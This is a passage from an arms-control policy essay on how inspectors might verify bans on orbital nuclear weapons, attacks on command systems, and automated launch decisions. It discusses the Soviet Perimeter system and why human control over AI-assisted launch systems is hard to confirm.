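Checking for a nuclear weapon in orbit would probably require an inspection before launch, which the Outer Space Treaty does not provide for, or a spacecraft close enough to detect radiation. In high orbit, such a close approach would conflict with keep-out zones unless the agreement allowed inspections. To verify a promise not to attack command systems, Raju and Wan suggest checks at a limited number of sites, modelled on New START. They doubt that countries could exchange full lists of facilities, as India and Pakistan do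 for their nuclear installations. A full list would also show an adversary what to target.

Human control is harder to verify because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, inspectors cannot easily count AI as they can planes or missiles. An inspector could watch two officers turn their keys and still not know whether another circuit could launch the missile without them. A government could show the inspector its software, but it could not easily prove that this was the version in use, and it would fear revealing weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Specialists still disagree about how automatic Perimeter was, decades after its builders began to talk about it.

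A state that automated its launch decisions to frighten its enemies would have to tell them, publicly breaking its promise not to do so. But it could keep the system hidden if the aim was to reassure its own leaders, as it reportedly was for the Soviet Union with Perimeter, and no existing agreement would reveal it.
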